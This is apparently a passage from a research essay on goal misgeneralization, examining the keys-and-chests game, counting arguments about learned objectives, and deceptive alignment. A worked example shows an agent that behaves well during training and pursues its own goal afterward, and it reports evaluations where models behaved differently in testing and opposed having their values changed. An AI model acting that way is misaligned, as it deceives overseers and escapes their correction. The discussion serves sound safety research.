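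To infer from the keys game that an advanced system would seek resources, we also have to assume that its goal would apply far beyond the training tasks and that training wouldn't correct it. In the rebuilt game, ordinary training stopped producing agents that hoard keys once about 10% of levels had surplus keys. A system trained on many kinds of tasks would presumably encounter some where gathering more resources wastes time. Ngo and colleagues reply that the correlation between the goal and reward need not be perfect, because a policy might learn the goal along with narrow exceptions for cases where it doesn't help. This is possible, but the game provides no evidence for it, since the agents trained on enough surplus-key levels did well on the test.

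*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that goals may misgeneralize to some degree in new environments, but considers this less likely in a system trained to reproduce text from nearly all areas of human knowledge. The game can't settle this, because its agents began with random parameters and knew nothing about what keys are for. A system that does know might behave quite differently.

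More knowledge would not always help, however. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that uses one learned model to forecast the results of its plans and another to score them. If the scoring model is wrong, better forecasts can make the policy more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. In the keys-and-chests example, better forecasts would help an agent that wants chests but wrongly expects every key to open one, while an agent that values the keys themselves would only hoard them more efficiently.

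How much harm the mistake does depends on the environment. Marklund and colleagues, who study reward functions that confuse means with ends, identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

- The agent can't often visit the states that give high reward.
- There are valuable states that it can visit often but that give much less reward than average.

A level with few chests roughly has the first property, but it has the second only for a while, because each key disappears when the agent picks it up. If the keys reappeared, an agent that valued them could keep collecting them indefinitely and might never reach the remaining chests. Such a game would be a better model of an AI system that acquires resources without limit than the one Barnett proposed.

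In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing groups of AI agents through institutions, partly because they think training can't ensure that a model has the goals its developers intended. They call studies of goal misgeneralization the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence", and describe the keys-and-chests experiment as a case of "instrumental goal confusion". They correctly report that only half the keys in the experiment were useful.

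"Spontaneous" is misleading because the experimenters chose the ratio of keys to chests hoping the agent would learn the proxy. "Goal emergence" also goes beyond the measurements if it refers to the "internal goal structures" that Pierucci and colleagues discuss. The experimenters measured returns and watched the agent's behavior, and they said explicitly that their work did not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The results support the narrower claim that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended behavior after conditions change.

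### Counting the objectives that fit

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a wrong objective is likely when the training data can't distinguish between many objectives. In that case, they reason, there are many more ways for a mesa-optimizer to be pseudo-aligned than robustly aligned, so they conclude that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned.

The red-door maze gives a small example. Suppose training leaves n kinds of situation untested and an objective assigns each of them a value of 0 or 1. Then

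```
objectives that fit the training data    = 2ⁿ
objectives that are also right elsewhere = 1
```

The red-door maze has two untested situations, so one objective in four is right. With ten untested situations, one in 1,024 would be right. The example supplies the list of objectives, but to get a probability from it, we have to assume how likely training is to produce each one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to this kind of step in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly criticize the argument that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty, but their objection applies to any inference from "more numerous" to "more likely".

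They show that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. One of their examples is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trains on only 992 problems. The number of functions that get all of those problems right is

```
19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)
```

Almost all functions that fit the training data give wrong answers to most other problems. Trained networks still generalize, even though they are capable of fitting the training data and failing on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fail in this way. Those networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing would get 50%, while a network trained in the usual way scored 98.5%.

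This is a strong objection to counting every function equally, but it doesn't show that an agent will learn the right objective in a maze. The addition network's new problems are the same kind as its training problems, whereas a blue door is a new kind of situation, and the training mazes contain no evidence about whether it counts. Belrose and Pope also cite research in which training performance predicted test performance even when the test data looked fairly different, but the cheese maze and CoinRun are exceptions to that pattern.

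Another problem is that the count depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The 2026 forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* compares this to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. Similarly, the right objective in the red-door maze has a probability of 1/4 if the four objectives are equally likely, but 1/2 if we assume the agent learned either "door" or "red".

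Hubinger replied by counting the network's parameter settings instead of functions. Simpler functions correspond to more settings, so this count favors them and is consistent with networks generalizing. A rough representation gives each objective a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of bits needed to describe it. The lengths below are invented.

| Objective | Length if "red" is simpler | Probability | Length if "door" is simpler | Probability |
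|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door | 12 bits | 6% | 8 bits | 94% |
| Reach something red | 8 bits | 94% | 12 bits | 6% |
| Reach anything red or any door | 22 bits | Under 0.01% | 22 bits | Under 0.01% |
| Reach only red doors | 22 bits | Under 0.01% | 22 bits | Under 0.01% |

Three of the four objectives are wrong in both cases, but the probability of a wrong one falls from 94% to 6%. The reply therefore saves the argument by making it depend almost entirely on what is simple for a particular network. Hubinger acknowledged that we don't understand the parameter space well enough to do this count well. The experiments with colors and shapes suggest the same, since one set of networks preferred color and another preferred shape.

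The complexity of the intended objective may also matter. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if training finds simpler objectives more easily, then distinguishing the base objective from all simpler rivals gets exponentially harder as the base objective becomes more complex. There are about 2^ℓ descriptions shorter than ℓ bits, so each extra bit roughly doubles the number of rivals. "Open chests" is a short description, while an objective that captured what people want from an advanced AI system would presumably be long. But one training level can eliminate many rivals at once. For example, a single maze with a blue door rules out two of the four objectives in the table.

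In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one participant noted that placing the coin randomly in about 2% of CoinRun levels largely fixed the problem, although countless strange objectives would still have fitted the training data. Another replied that the counting argument is meant for AI systems that understand their situation, because such a system could have almost any goal and still perform well in training. It could pursue its goal by giving the right answers until training ends. The second commenter granted that such scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and that without it counting arguments provide negligible evidence of catastrophe.

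### An agent that hides its proxy

On AXRP, Hubinger extended the green-arrow maze to an agent that wants to reach the arrow but realizes that training selects for reaching the end of the maze. The agent goes to the end for as long as training could change it, then goes to the arrow once nobody will correct it. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an example on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are two training episodes and three episodes after training. If the agent goes to B in a training episode, training changes its objective to reaching A.

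| What the agent does | Visits to B |
|---|---|
| Goes to B in the first episode | 1 |
| Goes to A in the first episode and B in the second | 1 |
| Goes to A in both training episodes, then always to B | 3 |

The agent does best by its own standard if it behaves perfectly in training. The example stipulates that it knows all these facts, and the result depends heavily on that. Suppose instead that the agent can't tell which episodes belong to training and goes to B with probability p each time. Its expected number of visits is then

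```
1 − (1 − p)² + 3p·(1 − p)²
```

The first part covers the cases where the agent is caught during training, and the second covers the rest. The maximum is about 1.13, at p = 5/9. Knowing when training ends raises the expected number of visits to 3. Without that knowledge, hiding gains the agent very little.

Hubinger's extension adds several abilities to those of an agent that has merely learned a proxy:

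- It plans toward its own objective and compares the long-term results of different courses of action.
- It cares about what happens in later episodes, after training may have changed its parameters.
- It knows what training rewards and can distinguish this from what it wants.
- It understands that training will change it if it scores badly.
- It expects this threat to end at some point, and can recognize or guess when it has.

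Nobody has shown that a maze agent combines these abilities. Researchers have shown that the Sokoban networks can plan, but only within a single level. The 2022 key collector had no memory from one step to the next, so it couldn't have tracked how many episodes had passed. Its proxy is also of a different type, because picking up keys is a means to opening chests, whereas a deceptive agent pursues the base objective as a means to its own.

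Training on levels with surplus keys works because a hoarder scores worse there. But an agent that understood its training could leave the surplus keys alone on those levels, and its regret would be zero. Hubinger adds that the agent only has to recognize a difference between training and deployment, which is often easier than the designers' task of imitating deployment well enough to hide every difference.

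The maze examples therefore show how an agent could acquire a proxy, but evidence that a system could hide one has to come from elsewhere, partly from language models. Ngo and colleagues report that GPT-4, when asked whether news articles could have been part of its training data, classified them with 100% accuracy, though this does not show that it would look for the difference unprompted. Pierucci and colleagues cite more recent evaluations in which models behaved differently in testing than in deployment, or appeared compliant in tests while pursuing other objectives elsewhere. These results make the added abilities much less hypothetical than they were in 2019, but they do not show that the models' objectives arose in the same way as the key collector's.

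### Language models and unintended objectives

The closest language-model counterpart to the key collector in Barnett's game is the gridworld agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. It fetched a key when it needed one but, like the key collector, also responded to a key it didn't need. The two agents differ mainly in the source of that response. The key collector learned about keys on levels that the experimenters generated, with a reward they wrote, so they knew exactly how keys and reward were related. The language model received its task in a prompt, and its associations with keys came from earlier training. The researchers did not test their conjecture about these associations by changing the training, so the study doesn't establish that training gave the model an unintended objective.

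Pierucci and colleagues also describe research that looks for objectives without a gridworld. The researchers asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models had more coherent preferences, and simple probes could recover the fitted utilities from the models' internal activations. Some preferences were clearly unintended. In some contexts, models valued their own well-being above humans' well-being, and larger models were more opposed to having their values changed.

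As in the maze experiments, researchers inferred an objective from choices, and nobody had deliberately trained the models to have it. There is also evidence about internal representations, which the keys-and-chests experiments lack. But there is no known proxy that matched the training objective and then diverged from it, and a stated preference between two outcomes is weaker evidence of a goal than a detour through a maze. The comparison also doesn't distinguish competent pursuit of a wrong goal from an undesirable pattern in the model's answers.

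A more direct comparison would be to train a language model on a text version of Barnett's game, rewarding it only for opening chests and always keeping keys scarce, and then test it with surplus keys. Running the same test before training would show how much the model already favored keys. If it made many more useless detours for keys after training, the experimenters could attribute the increase to the training. They could then repeat the experiment with larger models to see whether knowing what keys are for makes a model less likely to hoard them.
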